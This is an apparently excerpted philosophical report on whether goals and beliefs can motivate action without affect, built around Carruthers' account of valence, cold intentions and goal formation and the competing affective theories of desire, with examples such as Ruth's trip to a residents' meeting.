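# Can goals and beliefs motivate action without affect? Carruthers' argument and its competitors

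## The question and the distinctions it needs

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether goals or beliefs can motivate action without affect, the family of states that includes emotions, moods, pleasures and pains. On one old view, action requires some attraction or aversion, so an agent who found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would never do anything on purpose. Others think that a goal, or a belief about what is worth doing, can be enough. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, holds that pleasure or displeasure is at work in nearly all decision making, yet he treats goals as quite distinct from the desires that involve affect.

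Ruth expects the residents' meeting in her block of flats to be dull, but on Thursday evening she puts down her book, finds her keys and goes downstairs to attend it. If someone asked her on the way what she was feeling, she would say "nothing much". She isn't looking forward to the meeting, and she isn't worried about what the neighbours would think if she stayed away. What moved her to go?

Perhaps Ruth felt a slight unease at the thought of staying in, too slight to notice. Perhaps she decided to go last week, when the leaking roof did bother her, and was now only carrying out that decision. She may have wanted to go, in a sense of "wanted" that doesn't involve feeling. Or perhaps her belief that she ought to go was enough to move her. David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, thinks that people do many mundane things without affect, but the parties dispute whether Ruth's errand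 is one of them.

The answer matters for explaining what people do and for deciding whether a being with no feelings could want anything. Chalmers notes an argument that a being that couldn't want anything would have no interests, and so no moral status. He thinks this may become a practical matter with AI systems, which could be conscious before they have anything like affect.

Much behaviour raises no such puzzle. In *Which actions?*, Carruthers lists habits, the fine movements inside a skilled performance, and speeded responses such as a tennis player's return of serve, which can begin before the player consciously sees where the ball is going. He adds acts that an emotion triggers directly, like turning to run from a sudden threat. People do none of these things for reasons, even if they supply a reason afterwards. Most parties would agree that someone who opens the same window every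 morning without a thought may need no current motive for it. The dispute is about intentional actions, the ones that come from a decision, such as Ruth's trip downstairs.

### Affect, felt and unfelt

In *On Valence*, Carruthers counts pain, tiredness, discomfort and bodily pleasures among the affective states, along with desires, emotions and moods. These states are supposed to share valence, a positive or negative component that people ordinarily describe as pleasantness or unpleasantness. Many researchers now treat valence as a common currency for intuitive decisions, since it lets people compare things as different as a hot bath and a walk with a friend. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, adds a second dimension, arousal, which is how stirred up a person is. Boredom and panic are both unpleasant but differ greatly in arousal.

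This description allows a person to have the state without noticing it. Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, note that psychologists since William James have tended to assume that affect is conscious by nature. They argue against that assumption. In the best-known experiment supporting their position, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to see, then gave them a drink to pour. Thirsty participants poured and drank more after happy faces and less after angry ones. In a second study, thirsty people would pay more for the drink after the hidden happy faces. Neither group reported any change in how they felt.

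That is suggestive, but the evidence for "no feeling" is the participants' self-report, and people are poor at reporting affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) gives reasons to expect people to miss feelings they have, because attention to a task competes with awareness of one's affective state, and trying to inspect a feeling may weaken it. A later experiment had a less clear result. In *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence*, emotion words that participants could not see changed the potency of their conscious mood but not its pleasantness, and the paper grants that both camps can cite the result as support.

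It hardly matters in Ruth's case which camp is right. Either she had affect that was never conscious, or she had a faint feeling and missed it. In both cases, she could honestly answer "nothing much" even though affect was moving her. Carruthers goes further and counts the reward signals that the gut sends to the brain after sugar and fat as unconscious pleasure. Whether action needs affect is therefore a different question from whether it needs a conscious feeling, and a person can consistently say that it needs affect but not a conscious feeling.

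### Beliefs, desires, goals and intentions

*The Nature of Motivation* (Noggle 1997) describes a belief as the mental counterpart of an assertion and distinguishes it from a desire by direction of fit, meaning that a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is supposed to get the world to match it. Value beliefs are beliefs that something is good, bad, or ought to be done. Ruth's belief that the meeting starts at seven is an ordinary belief, and her belief that she ought to be there is a value belief.

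Desire is harder to define because it usually has several effects at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make some, find the thought of it pleasant, keep thinking about it, and judge that having tea would be good. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects is essential. On the most widely held theory, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Pleasure-based theories define desire by the pleasure instead, and good-based theories define it by the judgment that the outcome is good.

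Mogensen separates two senses of "desire". In the first, a person desires whatever she intentionally acts to bring about. In the second, she desires something only if it would evoke some positive affective response in her under the right conditions. "She must have wanted to go, or she wouldn't have gone" is trivially true of Ruth in the first sense and may be false in the second. In this report, a desire is affective if it consists partly of feeling or valence directed at its object, and non-affective if it disposes its owner to bring something about but contains no feeling or valence.

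A goal is a stored representation of an outcome that directs attention, planning and action until the agent reaches the outcome or drops the goal. *The Will*, by Carruthers, gives the example of a student who has to study for a test but would like to play a video game. Once the goal of studying becomes active, it directs the student's attention to things relevant to studying, prompts a search of memory (for where the textbook is, for example), and prepares the relevant movements while suppressing competing ones. An intention is a settled plan to act. Carruthers places goals and intentions on one spectrum, from the abstract (get the roof mended) to the specific (be downstairs at seven), and calls intentions "cold", meaning that they contain no affect themselves.

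Carruthers also disputes the usual account of direction of fit. In his view, a desire represents an option as valuable, correctly or incorrectly, much as a belief represents a fact, and it is mainly the resulting intention that is directed at changing the world. "Desire" therefore does not refer to quite the same state in his work as in Noggle's, which may explain some apparent contradictions between them.

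Desires of this kind lead to an intention through prospection. *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past* uses the word broadly, for the representation of possible futures in general. In the narrower sense that matters for the dispute, prospection is deciding by imagining the options and responding affectively to each. On Carruthers' account, a person imagines doing something, and the brain's valuation networks respond to the imagined outcome and its immediate consequences with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. That response then becomes part of the representation of the outcome, so the outcome seems attractive or repellent to the person. If Ruth decided last week by picturing another winter of buckets on the landing and wincing at it, she decided by prospection.

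### Hume's thesis and the belief-desire model

Most of the modern argument starts from *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of David Hume's eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, which argues that reason by itself never gives anyone a motive to act. Hume thought reasoning can do two things. It can trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, but a merchant adds up an account only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. It can also discover causes and effects, but Hume thought such a discovery would not move us if we were indifferent to both the cause and the effect. The prospect of pleasure or pain from something produces an inclination toward it or an aversion to it, which then spreads to whatever we believe will cause or prevent it. Reason therefore only directs an impulse that comes from elsewhere.

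Hume also concluded that reason alone cannot hold back a passion. To do so, it would have to produce an opposing impulse, and a faculty that cannot start an action cannot produce one. When reason seems to change what we want, it does so by correcting a mistake. For example, I may long for a fruit because I think it is delicious, but the longing stops once someone convinces me that it isn't.

The standard belief-desire model of action descends from this. It explains an intentional action by citing a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will help bring it about. Ruth wants the roof mended and believes that the meeting will vote on the money, so she wants to go to the meeting. As Noggle points out, the pattern repeats, and each new desire combines with another belief to produce a further desire, until she wants to find her keys. Present-day Humeans usually add, in Mogensen's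 summary, that beliefs and desires are distinct states and that any full explanation of how someone acquired a desire must mention an earlier desire. On this view, a belief alone neither moves anyone to act nor produces a desire that does.

The model characterises desire by the job it does together with belief, "not by the presence of any particular feeling" (Pettit 1998, *Desire*). Many people nevertheless take Hume's thesis to be that feeling drives action, partly because he used the word "passion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he classed the passions as impressions, which are vivid perceptions, and thought that most motivating passions arise from pleasure or pain, present or expected. This suggests that they involve affect. But he also counted among the motivating passions certain instincts, such as the bodily appetites, that produce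 pleasure and pain rather than arising from them, and he allowed for calm desires "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation".

Appealing to Hume does not settle whether a motive has to be felt, because he can be read as saying either that only affect moves us or that only desire does, whatever desire turns out to be. Some scholars also doubt that he belongs in the modern debate at all, and *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’* concludes that he cannot take part in it on its own terms.

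### Four claims that are easy to run together

"You can't act without feeling" might be a claim about the moment of action. Ruth's going downstairs depends proximally on affect if affect has to be at work while she goes. If she lost the affect halfway down, she would then have no motive to carry on.

Her action instead depends distally on affect if she needed affect last week to form the goal but can now act on the goal without it. Carruthers' own answer for human beings is of this kind. Evidence that people often act with no affect present counts against proximal dependence but not against distal dependence, which requires affect only when the goal is formed. Testing for distal dependence therefore means finding out how the goal was formed.

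Another claim is that desire by definition includes affect. In the simple version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be the case and displeasure in its seeming not to be. This definition does not by itself establish proximal dependence. One would have to add that every intentional action comes from a desire, and anybody who thinks that goals or beliefs can motivate action unaided will reject this. Even with that premise, a person can have a disposition to be pleased without having any affect at the time. Ruth may be disposed to be delighted by a dry ceiling and have no affect, conscious or otherwise, on her way to the meeting. The definition would also have to require occurrent affect, meaning affect that is going on now, in every desire that moves someone.

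Finally, some philosophers hold that a belief can move an agent with no further state. Noggle calls this position cognitivism, and in his version the belief has a thin content, roughly that there is some reason to bring a certain thing about. Suppose Ruth's judgement that she ought to go makes her uneasy about staying in, and the unease gets her out of the door. Her belief started the process without any earlier desire, which already conflicts with the usual Humean account of where desires come from, but it did not move her by itself, as cognitivism requires. Showing that she had no affect that evening would not help the cognitivist much either, since a goal or a non-affective desire might have moved her.

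All four claims concern what causes action. Noggle separates this question from the debate over whether desires give people reasons that justify acting. Ruth's desire to see the roof mended might justify her going even if her fear of the chairman caused it.

### People, or any possible agent

The meaning of each claim also depends on its scope. Affect might be psychologically necessary for action, meaning that humans are built in such a way that they cannot act without it. It might also be necessary in a stronger sense, for any possible agent. This stronger necessity could be conceptual, so that "an agent that acts on purpose without affect" would be a contradiction in terms, like "a married bachelor". Or it could be metaphysical, so that no such agent could exist even though the description contains no contradiction. In the same way, there could be no water without hydrogen, even though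 no one could learn this just from knowing what the word "water" means.

Writers on motivation do not always say which they mean, and an apparent conflict can disappear once the difference is clear. Mogensen asks whether an agent could govern itself by rational judgement without having any affective states. He argues that the Humean theory rules out such an agent if the theory covers every possible mind and "desire" is meant in the affective sense. He finds that the theory's best-known recent defenders do not accept both conditions. David Lewis and Michael Smith do not rely on an affective conception of desire. Neil Sinhababu does, but he restricts the theory to human psychology.

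Scope also determines how evidence bears on the claim that action requires affect. One person who acted intentionally without any affect would refute the claim, whether it is about humans or about all possible agents. Patients who lost their feelings and stopped acting would support only the claim about humans, however many such patients there were, because they might show only how human brains are wired. Such cases can do little to test a definition of desire, since someone who defines desire as involving affect can always reply that a patient who kept acting did so without desiring anything.

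## Carruthers: affect forms our goals, and goals then act alone

In *Valence and Value* (2018), Carruthers argued that intentional action depends on affect only distally, in that we need affect to form goals, but those goals can then motivate action without it. A footnote limits the claim to what is psychologically necessary "in beings like us", so a different kind of creature that acted intentionally without ever feeling anything would not refute him.

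Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Valence is one natural kind. All affective states share it, and it is the common currency in which people compare their options.
2. Goals and intentions can start an action and control it to the end without any affect at the time.
3. People form their goals and intentions by making decisions, and affect settles those decisions.
4. A belief that something is good does not motivate anyone by itself. It has to engage some affect first.
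5. So every action that comes from a decision depends on valence, at least distally.

On this view, if nothing about the leak or the meeting had ever bothered or attracted Ruth, she would not have formed an intention to go, whatever she believed about residents' duties.

The premise about value beliefs rules out such beliefs as a separate source of goals. If Ruth's belief that she ought to go could produce the intention by itself, she could act without any affect. Even with that premise, the conclusion follows only if nothing besides affect and belief could give rise to a goal, and someone who thinks that people have non-affective desires will object that Carruthers has left these out. He would probably reply that such desires are goals. In *Pleasure and (Affective Forms of) Desire*, Carruthers (2025) holds that the ordinary notion of desire covers two very different kinds of state, with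 goals and intentions in one and affective desires in the other. A "desire" with no feeling in it would then be a goal, and one could still ask how the person came to have it.

The argument also needs intentions to be a distinct kind of state. If they were desires in Carruthers' affective sense, every intention would contain some affect, and nobody could act on an intention without affect. If they were beliefs, some beliefs would motivate people directly, and it would be harder to explain why value beliefs can't. Carruthers (2025) rejects both reductions in *Peter Carruthers's "Explaining our Actions"*. He is also unpersuaded by the proposal that beliefs and intentions are both commitments to a proposition, but that someone who intends something is committed to making it true.

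### Valence as the currency of choice

A natural kind is a grouping that exists in nature, like gold, rather than one people create for their own purposes, like weeds. Carruthers suggested in 2018 that researchers know enough about the causes and effects of valence to count it as a natural kind. *On Valence* (2023) gives more detail, describing affective states as clusters of features that regularly occur together. Someone who meets a grizzly bear in the forest appraises it as dangerous, and her body may begin to react before she is conscious of seeing it. The appraisal raises her heart rate, prepares her legs to run and makes the bear's approach seem bad. Only the last of these effects is valence, and the urge to run is a separate effect of the same appraisal.

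Besides guiding decisions, valence affects learning and attention. If an apple tastes better or worse than someone expected, the value their brain stores for apples goes up or down a little. Carruthers also describes someone who is proofreading an article, reads the word "island" and suddenly starts thinking about a holiday in the Caribbean. The memory of the holiday was still unconscious when its positive valence attracted the person's attention.

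The case for a single kind is that one sort of signal seems to do all of this. The kind is less unified than that suggests, because positive and negative valence run through largely separate brain networks, and Carruthers grants that they are two types of representation which people can compare directly. He thinks "common scale" may be a better phrase than "common currency". This hardly matters for the argument about action, which requires only that people can trade one off against the other. Carruthers (2024), in *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"*, gives the example of someone deciding whether the honey in a hive is worth the stings.

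In the simplest version of the models that Carruthers relies on, people compare options by multiplying the value of each outcome by the likelihood of getting it, then subtracting the effort it would take. Suppose a dry ceiling is worth 20 to Ruth, her vote would raise the chance of a repair by one in ten, and the effort of going downstairs counts as 1. Going is then worth 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1, which is more than staying in if an evening at home counts as 0. On Carruthers' account, the 20 for the ceiling and the 1 for the effort are both degrees of valence, meaning how good the dry ceiling seems when she pictures it and how unpleasant the effort seems. The one in ten is an estimate of likelihood and has no affect in it.

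The evidence supports slightly less than Carruthers needs here. Studies of choice give good evidence that people weigh very different things on a shared scale, but that scale need not measure pleasantness, just as price doesn't. Carruthers identifies the two partly on anatomical grounds. He locates positive valence in networks that link the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, with the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, and researchers think the orbitofrontal cortex codes the value of outcomes. This overlap is suggestive, but the same region could serve two functions. The experiment in which hidden happy faces made thirsty people offer more for a drink may be better evidence, because a change in affect, if that is what the faces produced, changed how much people thought the drink was worth.

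### How a value belief gets its force

Suppose an argument persuades Daniel that kindness to insects is good, and he then finds a beetle in the bath. On Carruthers' account, the belief alone won't make him rescue it. He can think "it would be good to save it" with as little feeling as he thinks that beetles have six legs, and still drown it. Carruthers allows three ways for such a belief to motivate action, and all of them involve affect.

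Daniel may want other people's approval. His partner shares his new opinion and would think well of him for saving the beetle, so he pictures telling her about it, and the picture is pleasant. Carruthers can expect nearly everyone to have this motive to some degree, because in *On Valence* he counts signs of liking or admiration from one's community among the primary reinforcers, meaning things whose value natural selection has fixed, such as food for the hungry. But Daniel's own belief contributes very little to this motive. He would have much the same motive if he knew his partner's opinion and didn't share it.

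Admiration for people of principle can motivate Daniel even when no one is watching. He admires those who live by their convictions and would like to be one of them. He now believes that kindness to insects is good, so washing the beetle away would be a small betrayal of himself, and the thought of it is unpleasant. This time his own belief matters, because it determines which act would live up to his principles. But he still isn't motivated by concern for beetles. If the argument had persuaded him that insects are pests and ought to die, the same admiration would have led him to turn on the tap.

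The belief may also change how good the act itself seems to him. Expectations can change how pleasant or unpleasant a sensation is. In studies that Carruthers cites, people who expected a wine to taste good found it tasted better, and people who expected to smell body odour found the smell worse. In the placebo effect, people who expect less pain feel less. If a moral belief works the same way, then when Daniel imagines the beetle walking off along the windowsill, that outcome will seem more attractive to him than it would have last week. He will want to save the beetle, and this desire need not depend on his partner's approval or his opinion of himself.

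This is the most interesting of the three because the belief and the resulting motive have the same object, but it is also the one the evidence supports least. The wine drinker expects the wine to be pleasant, whereas Daniel's belief that kindness is good is not a prediction about how anything will feel. He could hold it while expecting the rescue to be a nuisance. Another of Carruthers' examples comes closer. Leaping from an aeroplane can be terrifying or exhilarating, depending on whether you believe that your parachute works. Here the feeling does follow from a belief about the world, but the belief is about whether you are about to die, which people readily have feelings about. The wine and placebo studies do not show whether an ethical conclusion reached by argument changes affect in the same way.

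Many people accept a moral argument and carry on as before. This is weak evidence that value beliefs don't motivate action by themselves, because a belief might provide some motivation that laziness outweighs. A better test would be to find people who keep their value beliefs but lose the accompanying affect, which is why cases of brain damage matter so much to this dispute.

### What changed between 2018 and 2025

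In the abstract of his 2018 article, Carruthers gives valence a fundamental role in motivating "all kinds of intentional action". He compares two theories of valence, one on which it represents value and one on which it is an intrinsic quality of experience, and notes that valence is "directly motivating" on both.

By 2023 Carruthers had stopped saying that valence motivates action "directly". In *On Valence*, he argues that valence helps to settle what people decide, the decision produces an intention, and the intention motivates the action. Valence can also draw attention to its object and so strengthen an urge that the appraisal has already caused. Carruthers was replying to philosophers who think that valence is a kind of command, and who count it in their favour that a command would motivate people directly. He answers that nobody has shown that valence motivates people directly, and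 adds that the brain networks for valence are quite different from the ones that hold active goals and plan movements.

Part of this may be a change of wording. Calling pain directly motivating can mean that a person in pain needs no further desire to be rid of it to be motivated to act, or that no other state comes between the pain and the action. Someone could consistently accept the first claim and deny the second, which may be roughly Carruthers' position.

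He also became more careful in 2023 about how much the claim covers. *On Valence* calls valence the common currency "at least" of intuitive decisions, which people make without reasoning in words. This leaves open whether valence also underlies decisions reached by such reasoning, as when Ruth argues with herself about whether to go. Carruthers says that "some believe" it does, and the works he cites for this view are his own, including the 2018 article.

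A year later, Carruthers (2024) returned to the stronger view in *Human Motives*. He uses the science of affect to build a new version of motivational hedonism, the theory that people do everything for pleasure or to avoid displeasure, and then tries to refute it. He accepts the hedonist's premise that pleasure and displeasure are the common currency of all human and animal decisions. It seems to follow that someone who saves a stranger's life does it to feel good or to escape feeling bad. Carruthers replies that the anticipated pleasure represents the rescue as valuable. The rescuer acts because saving the life strikes her as worth doing, and she need not think about how she will feel afterwards. By the same reasoning, Daniel could save the beetle for the beetle's sake, provided that his belief really has changed how the rescue seems to him.

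In 2025 Carruthers set out an accompanying account of desire. When someone desires an action or outcome, he thinks, pleasure is part of how she represents it. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he says that most philosophers have the explanation backwards, since they define a pleasure as an experience that one wants to have or continue. People often take pleasure in finishing a tedious job, but they rarely want the finishing to go on or another such job to follow. He also thinks it unclear what it would mean to desire something one knows one already has.

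Desires also have a motor side. A person who sees a plate of chocolates begins to reach for one, and will complete the movement unless something inhibits it. Carruthers does not think this urge counts as a reason when the person is deciding. It influences the decision only indirectly, because holding back takes effort and effort is unpleasant. On his account, then, affect can produce behaviour either directly, through such urges, or through decisions. In *Affect-Caused Action*, Carruthers (2025) argues that people often mistake behaviour that an emotion causes directly for the pursuit of a goal. Such behaviour does not support the claim that decisions depend on valence, however strong the emotion.

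Carruthers' shift from direct to indirect motivation looks firm, but it is less clear whether he also retreated from saying that valence plays a role in all decision making to saying that it does in most. Carruthers (2025), in *Decision-Making and Goals*, called valence the common currency of "all decision-making". A month later, in a post of May 2025, he described its role in decision making as "near-ubiquitous". He seems to have been more cautious about scope in some places than in others.

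His view of value beliefs changed further. In 2018 he held that they had no motivating force of their own. In *Belief, Judgment, and Knowledge*, Carruthers (2025) allows that the idea that moral judgements motivate directly "contains an element of truth". An example in a companion piece, *Belief and Knowledge* (Carruthers, 2025), may show what that element is. A juror reflects on the evidence and makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty. Carruthers argues that the result is often an intention, although everyone calls it a belief. The juror has committed herself to thinking and acting from now on as if the defendant were guilty, and when something reminds her of that commitment, she may simply act on it.

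Daniel may have done the same. If he made up his mind that kindness to insects is good, he committed himself to acting on that assumption, and seeing the beetle may directly cause him to fetch the glass. Or he may remember having made up his mind and act from a desire to be consistent, which would involve affect. In the first case, Carruthers can still say that no value belief moves anyone by itself, because what moved Daniel was an intention. Those who think that moral judgements motivate may feel that Carruthers has conceded most of what they wanted and is just calling the judgement an intention. But he has not conceded that the commitment could have formed without affect.

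### How a cold intention resists temptation

On her way down to the meeting, a neighbour invites Ruth in for a glass of wine. The wine is attractive, and on Carruthers' account her intention to attend the meeting involves no pleasure that could compete with it, so one might expect her to give in every time.

Part of his answer is that an intention can trigger affect even though it contains none. In *The Will*, Carruthers points out that people value being steadfast. When Ruth recalls her intention, the thought of sticking to it may itself be attractive, and she then has an affective desire to carry on. Goals also change how other things feel. Progress towards a goal is pleasant and an obstacle is unpleasant, so when she notices that the wine would make her miss the vote, accepting it appeals to her less and she stops considering it.

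The rest of the answer relies on suppression, which needs no affect, as in the case of the student who has to study. Attention works partly by suppressing its competitors, so while Ruth is thinking about where the meeting is and what she will say about the roof, she attends less to the wine. Her plan of going downstairs also suppresses rival plans, and each smaller choice within it (this staircase, that door) suppresses its own rivals. People therefore tend to continue with a plan once they have started it.

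Only this suppression of rivals supports the claim that goals can act alone. If Ruth keeps going because wavering would feel bad, then her action on the stairs depends proximally on affect. Carruthers can accept this for many ordinary cases, since he needs only that goals can sometimes motivate action without affect. But it makes his claim harder to confirm, because an observer cannot tell whether someone who resists a temptation is relying on the suppression of rivals, on a wish to be steadfast, or on both.

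Carruthers doesn't think that one intention is intrinsically stronger than another. An intention may be stronger because more of a person's other plans depend on it or more of her values support it, but that strength comes from those plans and values. The general capacity to carry out intentions does vary. It grows as the prefrontal cortex matures, so teenagers find it easier over the years to stick to long-term goals, and Carruthers cites research that attributes the symptoms of ADHD to delays in the same process. It also varies from day to day. After a sleepless night, people react more emotionally and control their reactions less well.

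These findings fit his picture, but they don't isolate the part that works without affect. A maturing prefrontal cortex might get better at suppressing rival plans, or it might calm the emotions that make those plans attractive. A tired person may be less able to maintain her goals, or she may just feel stronger temptations. Carruthers himself says that much of what people call willpower is closer to emotional intelligence. People who manage to put off a reward often do it by changing the situation, looking elsewhere or thinking about the reward differently. Ruth would be using the same skill if she changed her affect by reminding herself that her neighbour's wine is usually terrible.

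### Did affect form every goal?

Ruth intended to find her keys because she was going out and knew that the door would lock behind her. She didn't imagine both finding them and leaving them behind, then choose whichever seemed more pleasant. So Carruthers must mean that tracing an intention back through the larger goals it serves always leads to a decision that affect settled. He can't plausibly mean that every intention comes from its own affective decision.

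One of Carruthers' own examples is harder to trace back to affect. In *Mental actions*, Carruthers (2025) describes an experiment in which people watch a field of moving dots and press one key if the overall movement is to the right and another if it is to the left. Activity builds up in two competing groups of neurons, one for each key, and the person has decided when activity in either group reaches a set level. This description does not mention pleasure or displeasure. They may help to set the level, which depends on how the person trades speed against accuracy, but the movement of the dots tips the decision towards one key or the other.

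Carruthers could say that the participant is only carrying out an earlier plan, to press whichever key matches the dots. She adopted that plan from the experimenter's instructions. A reader who commented on the piece called it "presumably a passively formed decision on the basis of experimental instruction". Affect may still have played a part earlier. She may have come for the money or out of curiosity, and it would have been embarrassing to refuse once she had sat down. This is plausible, but the experiment gives no evidence for it. Someone who already doubted that goals need affect could say that people simply adopt many of the goals others give them.

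The example of the juror raises a similar difficulty. If she forms an intention when she makes up her mind about the defendant, as Carruthers now thinks, then weighing the evidence has produced that intention. Affect, such as the pleasantness of a guilty verdict, should not explain why she committed herself to "guilty" rather than "innocent", though it may explain why she took the task seriously and perhaps why she stopped deliberating when she did.

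Existing goals also complicate Carruthers' view. In *On Valence*, he says that people generally choose the option with the highest overall valence when there is no conflict with goals they already have. A footnote in the same paper suggests that goals act as secondary reinforcers, things that have become pleasant or unpleasant through learning, so that the prospect of frustrating a goal is itself unpleasant. If goals influence new decisions only in this way, affect still plays a part in every decision, but goals depend on current affect rather more than the phrase "cold intention" suggests. If goals can also rule out an option without affect, then people make some decisions, and form some new goals, on the basis of old goals alone.

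The claim that affect forms our goals can become too easy to defend, because everyone has had feelings since infancy and a determined search will find some affect in the history of any goal. To be informative, the claim must mean that without the affect, the person would have formed another goal or none. Researchers could test this by dulling people's affect while they take on new goals, to see whether they take on fewer or different ones, and then dulling it at a later stage, while they pursue goals they already have. Carruthers' account predicts a large effect while the goals are forming and a smaller one afterwards. Researchers would have to be careful about what they dulled, since people can feel pulled towards a reward without taking pleasure in it, and a goal might come from the pull.

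Carruthers has good evidence about the kind of choice that decision scientists usually study, where people compare outcomes that are worth more or less to them. Ruth's decision about the meeting was probably of that kind. For goals that people adopt from an instruction or reach by weighing evidence, he makes a reasonable guess that affect played a part earlier, and his conclusion about every goal depends on that guess.

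## The view that wanting requires feeling

Suppose Carruthers is right that an intention without affect can get Ruth to the residents' meeting. She would probably still say that she didn't want to go. Several philosophers think she would be right, because wanting something, in at least one sense of the word, involves feeling something about it.

### The boring meeting

Mogensen gave a short argument for an affective sense of "want" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. He begins with the widely held theory that desire is just a kind of motivation. If so, nobody ever intentionally and voluntarily does something she doesn't want to do, because doing it shows that she was motivated to do it. But people do say "I don't want to go to this meeting, but I have to", and this seems to be true even when nobody is dragging them there. So "want" must have another sense, and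 Mogensen finds it very plausible that this is the affective one.

He adds that the affective sense explains how people can sacrifice their own interests. On Thursday evening, Ruth went to a meeting that didn't appeal to her at all instead of spending the evening with her book. This was a sacrifice if her feelings determine what she wants, but not if her strongest desire is by definition the one she acts on, because then she did what she most wanted.

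The two uses of "want" are hard to deny, but it is less clear that the second is about feeling. Ruth has no positive feeling about going to the meeting, but she also has no wish to go for its own sake. She is going because of the roof. "I don't want to go" might mean only "I wouldn't go if it weren't for the roof". To separate the two readings, we would need to ask whether a person wants something that she pursues for its own sake but feels nothing about.

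Mogensen's argument is about what wanting is, and it doesn't settle whether motivation requires affect. He describes someone who is motivated to go to a meeting but has no positive emotion about going. She may still feel strongly about the meeting's purpose, so this isn't yet a case of action without affect. But anyone who accepts his argument can also accept that people sometimes act without any affect, as long as they add that those people don't want, in the affective sense, what they are trying to bring about. Most philosophers who build affect into desire can say the same, since only a few also claim that motivation requires affect.

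### Wanting without acting, and acting without wanting

Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes the Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures who are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have thoughts, emotions and desires, but they can't behave in any way and aren't even disposed to. If such creatures are possible, a desire need not involve a disposition to act.

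Milligan's *Whimsical Desires* objects to the obvious reply that a Weather Watcher who wants sunshine has a disposition to act because she would bring it about if she could. It argues that if a disposition can have any triggering condition, including the removal of every obstacle, then it is trivial that everyone who desires something has a disposition to bring it about. More ordinary cases also support Strawson. In an example from Roughley's *Wanting and Affect*, a mother wants her child to apologise without any prompting from her, so she can't act on that desire without frustrating it.

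Strawson's other creatures, the Aldebaranians, are the reverse of the Weather Watchers. They have beliefs, sensations and thoughts but are incapable of affect. They also have "M states", which combine with their beliefs to make them move in ways that look purposive. Strawson allows that some people would call the M states desires, but he defends a view on which desire has an essential connection to affect. Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher who had independently invented a similar example, quotes Strawson's description in the blog post *Galen got there first* (2005). He tentatively reads Strawson as holding that the connection is metaphysically necessary, like the one between water and hydrogen.

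Roughley accepts the lesson of the Weather Watchers but asks why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to feeling. Strawson warns philosophers not to assume that every possible mind is like ours, and Roughley thinks Strawson ignores his own warning when he says that creatures without affect couldn't desire anything. If the Weather Watchers lost their capacity for pleasure and displeasure, they could still set standards for the weather and note whether each day met them. Roughley calls these creatures the Disaffected Weather Watchers. He admits that we might not call what they have left "wanting" in the everyday sense, but points out that the everyday sense is flexible. When cleaners at your office door say they want to empty your rubbish bin, you don't conclude that they are looking forward to it.

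The disagreement is largely over which states deserve the name "desire", so I can't see how thinking harder about the creatures would settle it. Strawson and Roughley are closer than they seem about what motivates action. An Aldebaranian Ruth would still find her keys and go downstairs. Strawson says only that such behaviour "looks like" purposive behaviour, so he may doubt that it is intentional action, but nothing in his example suggests that a creature needs affect to move reliably towards an outcome.

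### Pleasure in what one imagines

Declan Smithies has worked out the most detailed recent theory of this kind in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. He starts from Strawson's version of the pleasure-based definition, which defines wanting something by how you would feel if you came to believe that you had got it or hadn't. He then describes Charlotte, who once watched an obscure sport called bossaball and would like to see it again. The appeal lies in not knowing whether she ever will. She would lose interest if she learned either that she was going to see it or that she never would. So she wants to watch bossaball, but she isn't disposed to be pleased on learning that she will.

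Smithies therefore proposes that to desire something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure when you imagine having it or displeasure when you imagine not having it. The feeling must be about what you imagine rather than the act of imagining it, so someone who enjoys imagining the gruesome scenes of a horror film need not want to live through them. The more pleasure you are disposed to take in the imagined outcome, the more you want it. In *Affect, desire and interpretation*, Williams (2023) uses a similar link between valence and strength of desire to explain how one person can want something more than another person does.

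Smithies thinks his theory explains how people know what they want. If someone offers you another glass of wine, you can imagine drinking it and notice whether the thought is pleasant, without having to infer what you want from what you do. This is convincing for wine, but less so for things people want only as a means. Roughley's cleaners know straight away that they want to empty the bin, and it seems unlikely that they first imagine an empty bin and check how they feel.

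Another argument concerns reasons. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thought this state gives him no reason to turn on radios. If everything we desire for its own sake gives us some reason to act, as Smithies believes, then the man doesn't desire to turn them on. Smithies says the man takes no pleasure in the thought of doing so.

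The radio man is an example of someone who pursues a thing for its own sake without feeling anything about it. Most people would probably hesitate to say that he wants the radios on, which supports Mogensen's reading of "want". But we also can't see any point in what he does, and we might respond differently to a person who felt nothing while pursuing something worthwhile, such as a cure for a disease. Shaw, unlike Smithies and others, doubts that the way affective experiences feel explains why desires give us reasons, and looks instead to the function of those experiences.

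In an earlier article, *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss insist that the radio man turns on radios intentionally, whatever his case shows about reasons. He will enter a room if he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. They say that affective experience "is not necessary for motivating action", and that a creature without any could have states that motivate it just as ours motivate us.

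Smithies goes further in his later paper and gives up Hume's thesis that every action needs a desire. He considers a man who does his duty but takes no pleasure in the thought of doing it and no displeasure in the thought of failing. On Smithies' account, this man has no desire to do his duty and does it because he believes it is right. Smithies has perhaps the most thoroughly affective theory of desire, yet he can accept more easily than most that Ruth acted without affect. He even accepts the claim about value beliefs that Carruthers rejects.

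### Wanting while asleep

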